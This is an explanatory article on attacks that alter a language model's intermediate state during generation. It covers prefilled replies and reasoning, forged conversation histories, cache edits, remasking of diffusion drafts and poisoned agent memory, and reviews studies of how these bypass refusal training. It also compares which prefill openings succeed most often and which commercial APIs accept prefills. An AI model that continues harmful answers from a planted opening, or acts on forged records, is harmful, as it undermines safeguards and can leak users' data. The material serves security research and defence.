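# Attacks that tamper with a model's intermediate states during generation

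## What is an intermediate state, and what does it mean to tamper with one?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces its output in steps. Its intermediate state is the partial work that each step produces for later steps to use, such as the words written so far, a passage of reasoning, a half-finished draft, or an agent's notes. Every later step builds on this work, so someone who alters it can change the final answer without changing the user's question.

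The process is a loop. Let $x$ be the request, $s_t$ the state after step $t$, and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. One turn of the loop is then

$$s_{t+1} = F_\theta(x, s_t).$$

Most systems choose at random among the more likely continuations, so $F_\theta$ is really a draw from a probability distribution, but the loop is otherwise the same. Tampering with the state means replacing $s_t$ with some $\tilde{s}_t$ that the model did not produce, then letting the loop continue. The attacker does not have to write the rest of the answer, because the model computes it from $\tilde{s}_t$ as it would from any other state.

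### Five versions of the loop

The commonest version is token-by-token generation. A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them: 201,088 for the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this distribution as $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The state is simply the text so far. If an attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, a move known as a prefill, the model draws its next token from

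$$P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}),$$

and nothing in that expression records that somebody else chose the first $k$. In practice the software also stores numbers it has already computed for earlier tokens, in what engineers call the KV cache. These numbers belong to the state too, and an attacker can alter them without changing the visible prompt, as *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes.

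In a conversation, the model still receives one continuous stream of tokens, with special markers called role tags dividing it by source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each tag is meant to convey. A user tag marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, from which it should continue. A tool tag marks text, such as a retrieved web page, that the model should use to inform its answer but never take instructions from.

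The model has no memory of the conversation between calls. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) points out that chat software creates the appearance of memory by resending all the previous messages with every request. Whoever assembles that history can therefore include an assistant message that the model never wrote.

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, usually between dedicated tags. The model first generates a trace $r$ from $x$, then generates an answer from $x$ and $r$. The trace is ordinary text, generated one token at a time, but it is unusually important because the answer is supposed to follow from it. Brůna and colleagues note that whether a user can edit the trace depends on the serving software, not on the model's weights.

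In an agent, the loop also includes tools and the software that runs them. The model writes a thought and then an action, typically a request to run a tool. The software runs the tool, appends the result to a running record called the scratchpad, and calls the model again with the whole record as input. Part of this state therefore comes from the tools, even when no one has tampered with it. For agents, then, the definition of tampering has to be slightly wider, so that it means substituting a record that the model and its tools would not have produced in normal operation.

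Diffusion language models instead begin with an answer made entirely of blanks, called mask tokens, and fill them in over many passes. *ReMaRL* (2026) describes the state as a row of $L$ positions, each holding either a vocabulary token or the mask symbol, with $x^0 = \text{mask}^L$ at the start. The standard account is *Large Language Diffusion Models*, in which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called LLaDA. On each pass, the model predicts all the blanks at once. The software keeps some of the predictions, in one common variant those with the highest probability, and turns the others back into blanks. Nie and colleagues track progress with a time variable that runs from 1 (all blank) to 0 (finished). When it moves from $t$ to $s$, a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions become blanks again on average. A 128-token answer spread evenly over 64 passes thus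 gains about two tokens per pass.

Once the software commits a token, it normally keeps that token fixed through every later pass. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) calls this the monotonicity assumption. Nie and colleagues use "remasking" for holding back weak predictions, but in the literature on attacks it usually means turning a committed token back into a blank, which the ordinary schedule never does. One exception to monotonicity is the diffusion model in *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which can overwrite a filled position when its probability for a different token passes a set threshold. LLaDA has no left-to-right restriction, so a changed token in the middle of a draft affects what the model fills in on both sides of it.

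### Why the model does not check where its past output came from

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) reduces attention to a formula for the raw score between tokens $i$ and $j$, $a_{ij} = h_i^{\top} h_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers representing the two tokens. The formula has no term for who supplied either token. Role tags have some influence, because they are also tokens and affect the numbers that represent the tokens around them, but anyone who can write the state can usually write text under any tag they choose.

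Labelling a claim as the model's own thought can even make the model less likely to check it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's own thought and asked the model for an audit, then repeated the test with the same claim presented as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. The outside label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant effect in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the error in its own thought but flagged it 86.7% of the time in a memory entry. The study counted only explicit rejections of the claim, and models often reached the right answer without objecting, so it shows more about whether models would object than about whether they were misled. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 14 models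 more directly whether someone had altered the context.

### One request, followed through

A harmless example shows where an attacker could intervene. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

Codex first assembles a list containing instructions, tool descriptions, permissions, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model responds with a short piece of reasoning and a command to print the README. Suppose the project uses a database. Someone who could edit the reasoning at this point might insert a line saying that the project has no database, and the diagram might well omit it.

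Codex then runs the command and adds the contents of the README to the list. An outsider who once contributed to that file could have left a paragraph in it imitating the model's own reasoning. That outsider has no access to the state and relies on the model to mistake the paragraph for its own reasoning. An attacker who can change the agent's record has an easier job, and can alter the recorded file contents or plan directly.

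Next, Codex sends the whole list back to the model. Because the old list is an exact prefix of the new one, the server can reuse computation from the previous call, and altered cache entries would take effect during this reuse. The cycle may repeat many times. If the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter, a step called compaction. In early versions this was a plain-text summary, and a false sentence in the summary would replace the record that could have contradicted it.

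Finally, the model writes its message to the user. An attacker could write the opening words, reporting that the README already had a diagram, and the model would continue from there. If a diffusion model were writing the message, the attacker could instead wait until some words had settled, then blank them between two passes and put others in their place.

According to Bolin, Codex carries the model's reasoning from one call to the next in encrypted form, and only the server can decrypt it. This is relevant to defence against tampering.

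### What tampering leaves alone

An attacker might interfere with $F_\theta(x, s_t)$ in three places. Most published jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, change $x$. They reword the request, translate it, put it inside a story or append an optimised string of characters, and the model then produces every intermediate state itself. Other attacks change $\theta$, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight model until it stops refusing. A backdoor is also stored in $\theta$, but the attacker adds it during training, often through poisoned examples, so that the finished model behaves normally until a request contains a particular trigger.

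Tampering changes the intermediate state $s_t$ rather than the input. Singh makes the same distinction for diffusion models, between input-level and trajectory-level attacks. Singh assumes the attacker can read and change the draft between passes but cannot change the prompt or the weights.

Some attacks do not fall clearly on one side of the boundary. Forged reasoning pasted into a user's message is strictly a change to $x$, and the forger has no write access, meaning no way to change the state directly. It still belongs with tampering because it exploits the same dependence on earlier reasoning. The doctored README is similar, since its hostile text reaches the state through a tool that copied it faithfully. Whether an attacker has write access matters for defence, because locking the state against edits would stop someone from rewriting the record but would not keep out hostile text that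 a tool copies from a file.

### Refusals, and how researchers count failures

Most of these attacks aim to get past refusal training. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. According to Struppek and colleagues, the model usually learns to give high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request. Such training therefore acts most strongly on the first few steps of the generation loop, and a tampered state can put the model past those steps.

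Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or, most often now, another language model. The rate depends on several choices that differ from study to study.

The unit of counting is one of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes the share of responses that break the rules, and reads it beside the rate for the same requests with no attack. Many other studies count requests, and score a request as a success if any one of several tries gets through. That makes the number of tries decisive. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

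$$1 - (1-p)^K,$$

so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found an influential paper that had reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure allowed the best of 392 responses per request, the second a single response.

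Judges differ just as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, which accepts any reply without a stock refusal phrase, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the replies for specific and convincing content. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Readers cannot correct for this by assuming that one judge is always stricter. A third judge in the same study scored the translation attacks higher than the grading model did, at 62.7%, but scored a role-play attack lower, at zero compared with 37.3%.

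A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can report different failure rates for them even when their true rates are equal. Suppose each system fails half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the safe replies, so it reports a failure rate of 0.60. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 0.46. Its accuracy is 80% on both. Chouldechova and colleagues use this pair of rates to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ in safety. They also examined the requests behind one large benchmark and found that those listed as harmful included a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

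Three studies of tampering show how far apart the measurements can be:

| Study | Requests | Judge | Counts as success | Tries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brůna and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Top grade on a three-point scale | 1 |
| Struppek and colleagues | 179 from ClearHarm | The lower of two safety models' scores | At least 0.8 out of 1 for helpfulness to the harmful aim | 5 per strategy, 115 across all strategies |
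| Singh | 159 from HarmBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 or 5 on a five-point harm scale | 1 |

A 90% in one row and an 80% in another don't show which attack is stronger. Comparisons within a study are safer if the conditions match. Struppek and colleagues, for instance, gave the untampered model the same 115 tries per request as the attacked one.

Prefills also complicate judging because the attacker wrote part of the reply. Brůna and colleagues removed the inserted opening before scoring, and Struppek and colleagues also kept it from their judges, so that the attacker's words could not count as the model's failure.

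## Who can change a model's partial work?

An attacker might control the whole computer that runs a model, or might only be able to post a comment on a web page that the model will later read. Attackers fall roughly into five positions:

| Position | What the attacker can write | How often | Main cost | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs open weights | Anything: text, reasoning, drafts, cache, activations | During or between any steps | Hardware that can run the model | Targets of the misuse |
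| Calls an API that accepts prefills | The opening of the reply and, on some services, the reasoning before it | Once per request | The price of a request | Targets of the misuse |
| Calls an API and resends the conversation | Past replies and tool results and, on some services, past reasoning | Once per request, so between an agent's tool calls | The price of a request | Targets of the misuse |
| Places text where a model will read it | A web page, file or email, but no part of the state directly | Whenever a tool happens to fetch the text | Very little, with uncertain success | The user |
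| Controls storage, a relay or the serving hardware | Saved histories and plans, messages in transit, or cached numbers | Whenever the agent loads the record, sends a message or reuses the cache | A break-in, a malicious plugin or a trusted job | The user, and sometimes the provider |

The positions overlap. A developer who sends a prefill usually resends the conversation as well, and someone who runs open weights can do everything an API user can.

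### From a whole machine to a single request

A person who downloads open weights controls every part of the generation loop. They can stop after any token, rewrite the text and continue. They can also alter the activations, the numbers the network computes in its inner layers for each token. Singh's attack on diffusion models needs much less control. It requires only generation software that runs a function of the attacker's choice after each step, which common open-source libraries already allow. The main cost is hardware. Even for research, Struppek and colleagues ran two of their largest models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, in a compressed form with 4 bits per weight.

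An API user can reach the state only through the fields of a request. A prefill arrives once, before generation starts. A patient user could still intervene between any two tokens, by capping each reply at one token, editing the text and sending it back as the next prefill. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and a reply of $n$ tokens, the requests would contain

$$np + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With a 100-token prompt and a 500-token reply, that comes to 174,750 input tokens, compared with 100 for an ordinary request. Editing at every step is therefore possible through an API but wasteful, while on the attacker's own machine it costs almost nothing extra.

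Developers can also edit the conversation history that their software resends with each call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* includes an example in which the developer, not Claude, wrote the earlier assistant message. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has developers append each past reply and tool result to the next request. An agent makes a new request after every tool call, so a developer can rewrite the history many times during a single task.

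On some services the record includes the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* states that if a request includes tools, the developer must send the earlier reasoning back on every later call, or the server returns an error. The sample code passes this reasoning as ordinary text. If the request has no tools, the server ignores any earlier reasoning it receives. The users who can rewrite past reasoning on DeepSeek's service are therefore mainly those who build agents.

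Server-side storage removes some of this access. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so each later request contains only the new messages. Developers can still choose the ordinary method and send the whole history themselves.

### Which services accept a prefill?

Developers have harmless reasons to write the start of a model's reply. Starting with an opening brace, for instance, pushes the model to produce JSON, a structured data format, without introductory chat. At least six companies document some version of this feature.

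DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a beta option that forces the reply to begin with text the developer supplies. A companion field lets the developer supply the reasoning that comes before the reply, so one request can set both. Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode* describes a similar option for the opening of the reply, with examples on the Kimi K3 model. Alibaba Cloud offers a mode with the same name for its Qwen models and demonstrates it by having a model finish a half-written function.

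Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* presents prefilling partly as a safeguard. A company that runs a chatbot can open every reply with a promise to answer with care and respect, which makes it harder for a customer's message to override the company's instructions. Mistral gives one example of this, on an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, and reports no success rates. It also acknowledges that the same method can make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. A prefill can therefore strengthen or weaken a safeguard, depending on whether the company or its customer writes it.

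Companies that host other developers' models set their own rules on prefills, so whether someone can prefill a model depends on the host as well as the model. Huawei Cloud accepts prefills on the DeepSeek models it hosts. SiliconFlow accepts them on non-reasoning models and on Qwen3 with reasoning switched off, but not on DeepSeek's R1 series.

Anthropic lets developers write the start of the model's current reply, called a prefill, only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. Later models return an error. On the older models, developers cannot combine a prefill with extended thinking. The newer models still accept earlier assistant messages that the developer made up.

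### Why watching a draft is different from editing it

Someone with read access can see the intermediate state, but changing what the next step starts from requires write access. The distinction matters for Mercury 2, a diffusion language model that Inception Labs released commercially in February 2026, because its API can stream the draft while the model is still denoising it. Singh treats this streaming as evidence that access to the intermediate steps is "a design feature, not an artifact of research prototypes".

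The documentation supports that claim only for reading. Inception Labs' *Create a chat completion* lists a true-or-false option, "diffusing", which controls whether the streamed response shows the diffusion effect. For the newer Mercury 3, Inception Labs' *Streaming & Diffusion* says that each piece of the stream contains the full text at its current stage, and provides code for displaying it on a web page. In both cases the server sends the draft to the user.

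To carry out Singh's attack through the API, a user would have to send back an altered draft and have the server resume from it. The documented request has fields for messages, tools and settings such as temperature, but none for a partial draft or the step at which to resume. A catch-all field passes extra parameters to the model, so the documentation alone can't rule out an undocumented route. Singh demonstrated the attack on three open models, LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, whose weights people can run themselves. The experiments didn't include Mercury 2, so it is only a conjecture that customers of this API could carry out the attack.

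Read access could still help an attacker. A user who saw a refusal forming might reword the request and try again, though that would be an ordinary jailbreak.

Another Inception feature comes closer to giving users write access. Inception Labs' *Introducing the Inception API* describes a fill-in-the-middle service, in which the user supplies the text before and after a gap and the model fills it. This resembles a prefill at both ends of the output. However, Singh's attack depends on reopening tokens the model has already committed, and the service gives users no way to do that.

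### When the attacker is someone other than the user

The people in the first three rows of the table are users trying to get past a model's safeguards. Outsiders and intruders more often attack the user. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, offer a notation that separates their positions. They write the context of an agent at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t),$$

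where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is outside data such as web pages, $k$ is fixed knowledge including the system prompt, and $h_t$ is the stored history.

An outsider can add text only to $d_t$, and has to hope that the agent fetches it and then acts on it. An attacker with access to storage can change the history directly:

$$c_t^{*} = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t \oplus \delta_h),$$

where $\delta_h$ is the inserted material. Patlan and colleagues deliberately study a weak version of this attacker, who cannot touch the user's instruction, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code.

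How an attacker can reach $h_t$ depends on where the history is stored. Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude manage it centrally, which largely prevents third parties from tampering with it. Agents often keep it on the user's own device or with another company. Patlan and colleagues say attackers can get in through unprotected files on the device, cloud services that store the context, and compromised browser extensions. They cite a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that exposed chats and access keys as evidence that the danger is practical. That incident mainly shows that outsiders could read stored data. To tamper with a conversation, an intruder would also have needed to edit a record and have a model load it again.

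Outsiders can sometimes get text into an agent's storage without breaking in. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document that an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The attacker only has to write the text once, because the agent's own software retrieves it later. It is hard to say how often an outsider can tamper with the agent's work this way, since outsiders control neither the first reading nor the later ones.

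A relay is software that passes messages between an agent and a model, such as a gateway that offers many companies' models through one account. Whoever controls it can rewrite both the history sent to the model and the reply sent back. Other components are trusted in similar ways. Chu's examples are a hostile tool server that looks legitimate to the agent and a compromised sub-agent that passes malicious instructions to the agents working with it.

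Anyone who controls the serving hardware can also change the numbers the model has cached. Shared servers may hold cached work for many people. DeepSeek lets developers separate their end users' caches, but presents this as a privacy measure, not as protection against edits.

### The same edit can call for different defences

A user who inserts a fake earlier reply, in which the assistant agreed to take some action, probably wants help that the model would otherwise refuse. The provider then has to treat its own customer as the adversary and anything stored on the customer's computer as suspect. A thief who inserts the same reply into the user's saved history more likely wants money or private data, so the user and the provider both want to catch the change.

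One possible defence is a digital signature, a code attached to the record that no longer matches if someone alters the text. If the user's own software makes the signature, it can expose an edit by a thief who does not have the secret key. It can't stop a dishonest user, who has the key and can sign the forgery. To catch that user, the provider would have to hold the key instead.

A filter that looks for dangerous instructions in a model's output may stop a user who is trying to obtain them, regardless of who wrote the start of the reply. It is much harder for a filter to detect an agent leaking its user's home address, because an address is ordinary text. Patlan and colleagues give an example in which a corrupted plan leads an agent from a recipe search, through plausible steps, to this leak.

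Chu's survey makes a more general version of the argument. It divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the layers have separate trust boundaries. Real attacks often cross these boundaries, as Chu recognises, so a control at one layer may still catch part of an attack that began at another. For example, a filter on web pages could catch a hostile document before it reached the memory, but it could not inspect a false entry that an intruder wrote there directly.

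### Why tamper with a model whose weights are open?

An obvious objection to worrying about open models is that someone who has the weights could simply remove the safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusal. Other people have also published models with the safeguards already removed. Struppek and colleagues used one, an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, to write most of the prefills they tested.

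The objection is largely right for a skilled person with enough hardware. Making an open model resistant to prefills does not make it safe against users who can retrain it, and once someone has released an uncensored version, anyone can download it. This does not settle how uncensored models compare with prefilled ones.

When no uncensored version of a model is available, tampering is still easier than many other attacks that exploit access to the weights, which need substantial computing power or manual work for each new target. A prefill requires no training and no change to the weights, so an attacker can try it as soon as a developer releases a model. Struppek and colleagues' 23 main strategies also did not imitate the style of any particular model, so the researchers could prepare one set of prefills for each harmful request and reuse it across models from six providers.

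The objection is weaker still for hosted open models. A customer of Huawei Cloud cannot edit the DeepSeek weights on the company's servers, but can write the beginning of the reply. The largest open models need more hardware than most people own, so renting access may be their only practical option. However, a hosting company can screen requests and replies with filters that its customers cannot turn off. Struppek and colleagues point out that someone running the model on a private machine can disable such filters.

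The objection does not apply when the attacker and the user are different people. Removing the safeguards from one copy of a model has no effect on the copy that runs someone else's agent. To influence that agent, the attacker has to get something into its record, whether or not the weights are public.

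## Why does writing the start of a model's reply undo its refusal?

In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the reply, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model draws its first free token from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

The request $x$ is the same as before, but the model never chooses tokens 1 to $k$, where it would normally refuse. *J-Anchor* (2026) distinguishes fixed text that is a few words of agreement from a deep prefill, which is several sentences long and already contains part of the answer.

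Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and the model behaves as follows. The probabilities are invented.

| Point in the reply | Refuses | Agrees or keeps answering | Does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any text | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| After an affirmative opening | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If we count only answers that begin with agreement, an ordinary user gets a harmful answer with probability $0.001 \times 0.90 = 0.0009$, or about once in 1,100 tries. In 115 independent tries, the chance of getting at least one is only about 10%. An attacker who writes the opening removes the factor of 0.001 and has a 90% chance of success on the first try.

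More refusal training might cut the first factor from one in a thousand to one in a million. The model would then look a thousand times safer in ordinary tests, but the attacker's chance would still be 90%.

### The first prefill attacks

By 2023, researchers had attacks that searched for a string of characters which, when added to the user's message, made the model likely to begin its reply with agreement. Those attacks assumed that the attacker could write only in the user's part of the conversation. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, pointed out that this assumption makes no sense for open models, because their users control the entire input and can write the agreement at the start of the reply themselves.

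In a test of 485 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 0.4% when not attacked, by human judgement. Starting its reply with a plain affirmative opening raised this to 35%, and adding a few more words raised it to 91%. The extra words began the requested content and broke off mid-sentence, on the theory that this would make it harder for a model to switch to refusing. They made almost no difference on Vicuna, another open chat model, because the plain opening already succeeded about 85% of the time, according to an automated judge.

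The 91% figure needs some care because one author did all the labelling and counted a reply as harmful even if the model gave some harmful content and then backed out. Counting those replies is reasonable if the attacker only wants the content, but the successful replies were sometimes vague and possibly wrong. The automated judge put the rate for the same replies at 66%, apparently because it gave too much weight to apologies and stock refusal phrases.

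The attack was also quick to prepare. A helper model wrote each prefill in about a second, whereas searching for an optimised string could take an hour or two per request.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used the prefill feature in Anthropic's API against Claude models from 2.0 to 3.5 Sonnet. They reported success on all 50 requests for every model. However, they combined the prefill with a custom system prompt, so the result does not show how much the prefill achieved alone. Their judge also wrongly counted about 20% of Claude 2.1's replies as successes. Anthropic's newer models reject prefills.

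### How deep does refusal training go?

These results suggested a general flaw in refusal training. To explain this, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the model's later behaviour close to that of the base model, the version before any safety training.

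To measure this, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers, one token at a time, to a safety-trained model and to its base model. At each position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

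The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was well under way, the safety-trained model predicted much the same next token as a model with no safety training.

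This measurement is not conclusive on its own. Any two language models may agree more closely once a long passage has narrowed what can come next, so some of the decline might be unrelated to safety. Two other experiments strengthen the diagnosis.

Qi and colleagues reversed the attack by giving base models the opening words of a refusal and letting them continue. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. A model therefore needs very little safety training to look safe, as long as it learns to start with the right phrase. The safety-trained versions of these models began about 96% of their replies to harmful requests with one or two stock refusal phrases.

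The other experiment gave the safety-trained Llama-2 the first few tokens of the harmful answers:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Five tokens accounted for most of the increase in harmful continuations. The rate then levelled off, and even after 40 harmful tokens the model still avoided a harmful continuation in over 40% of cases. Most of the training's effect is therefore "a few tokens deep", but some of it reaches further.

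### Why would training stop at the opening?

Safety training unintentionally protects only the first few words of a reply, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the examples that models learn from. People who write example answers for training have no reason to write one that starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores replies that the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalizes how it behaves there.

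*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that even when a model is trained on full-length refusals, it learns mostly from their first words. Once a reply has begun with an apology, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds the same imbalance in the gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights during training. These are strong at early positions and weaker at later ones.

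If this is right, the weakness should also exist later in a reply, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* describes an attack that inserts harmful text at a random later point. Training can change how far refusal extends into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made unsafe tokens less likely well into a reply. Recovery training also extends refusal further.

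### Does the model stop recognising the request as harmful?

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether an affirmative opening misleads small open models about what the user wants. The study used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside the network, to estimate how strongly the model represented each request as harmful at the end of the user's message.

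On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The requests the model now answered scored 0.975 for harmfulness on average, against 0.055 for harmless ones. This was partly inevitable, because the model processes text from left to right and nothing in the reply can change how it has already represented the request. But the result does show that the model answered even though it had a strong signal of harm available.

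When Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, harmful continuations dropped sharply. The same thing happened in a base model, where harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Because a base model has no safety training to override, most of the prefill's effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began, with refusal training too weak at that point to overcome it.

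These detailed experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so their findings may not hold for much larger ones. The prefill itself also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, cutting refusals from 100% to 15%.

### Do newer models resist?

By 2026 developers had known about prefill attacks for more than two years. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, ran the largest test of whether developers had fixed the problem, trying 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models. The 179 main requests were unambiguously harmful and mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

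For each request they prepared five variants of each kind of prefill. Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if variant $v$ of kind $a$ succeeded on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. Their two measures, over the set of requests $R$, are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_{v} S(r,a,v).$$

The first figure is for an attacker who tries all 115 prefills on a request and needs only one to work. The second is for an attacker who uses only the most effective kind of prefill and gets five tries. Both figures favor the attacker, the second slightly more than it appears to, because the researchers picked the most effective kind after seeing the results. Neither figure is the chance that one particular prefill will work.

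The no-prefill baseline gives the plain request the same 115 tries. These are the results for the six recent models that Struppek and colleagues feature, with two rows for gpt-oss-120b, which they attacked in two ways:

| Model | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single kind, 5 tries | Any kind, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
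| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning prefilled | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

Prefilling adds less to an attack's success rate when the model already complies often without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which builds its own test from the same 23 kinds of prefill, subtracts the no-prefill success rate and reports only the increase. Prefilling adds 91 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking but only 16 for DeepSeek-R1, which usually complies without a prefill if someone keeps asking. Many Llama models do too, and the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B reached 93.3% with no prefill.

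DeepSeek-R1's high baseline is partly due to the choice of requests. On a second set of 313 requests, covering subjects such as disinformation, hate and non-violent crime, its rate was 21.7% without prefilling and 90.1% with it.

Taking the lower of the two judges' scores also lowers the figures. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the judges would have given rates of 95.5% and 100% separately, but requiring them to agree on the same reply reduced the rate to 75.4%. This rule makes false alarms less likely but may also miss some real failures. Nobody checked whether the harmful replies were factually correct.

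Larger models were no safer. Among the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, the any-kind rate was 96.6% with 1 billion parameters and 97.2% with 405 billion. In one Qwen family it rose with size, from 69.8% to 84.4%. Most models score close to 100% on this measure, which makes any benefit from size hard to detect. Vega and colleagues had found the larger of two Llama-2 models somewhat more resistant, at 51% compared with 66% for the smaller one. Still, the newer results give developers no reason to expect scale to solve the problem.

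### Which openings work best?

Averaged over the six models, generic agreement that did not mention the subject of the request succeeded on 19.6% of requests, one of the lowest rates. Agreement that named the subject, like the plain opening Vega and colleagues used, succeeded on 47.1%. Text imitating a system message succeeded on 73.7%, while invented scholarly citations and openings that announced a set of instructions each succeeded on about 67%. Prefills that scrambled the text, such as by reversing words, generally did badly.

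The ranking fits the idea that prefills work because the model continues the text as it normally would. An opening that names the topic and sets up an answer leaves fewer natural ways to continue than a vague promise to help. But the ranking varied between models. For example, switching to another language worked unusually well on gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking.

This spread makes it unreliable to test a model with only one opening. A developer who tried only a generic agreeing opening could conclude that the model is fairly robust, even if a different opening would undo its refusals most of the time.

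### What happens when the model reasons first?

With reasoning models, the attacker can choose where to write the prefill. Struppek and colleagues placed it at the beginning of the reasoning in their main tests on these models. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer.

The researchers counted these cases as successes. This seems right for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can read the reasoning, and the harmful material there was usually well organised. The figures for these models therefore measure harmful text anywhere in the output. They would overstate the danger on a service that hid the reasoning from its users, but the study gives no separate rate for final answers, so it is unclear by how much.

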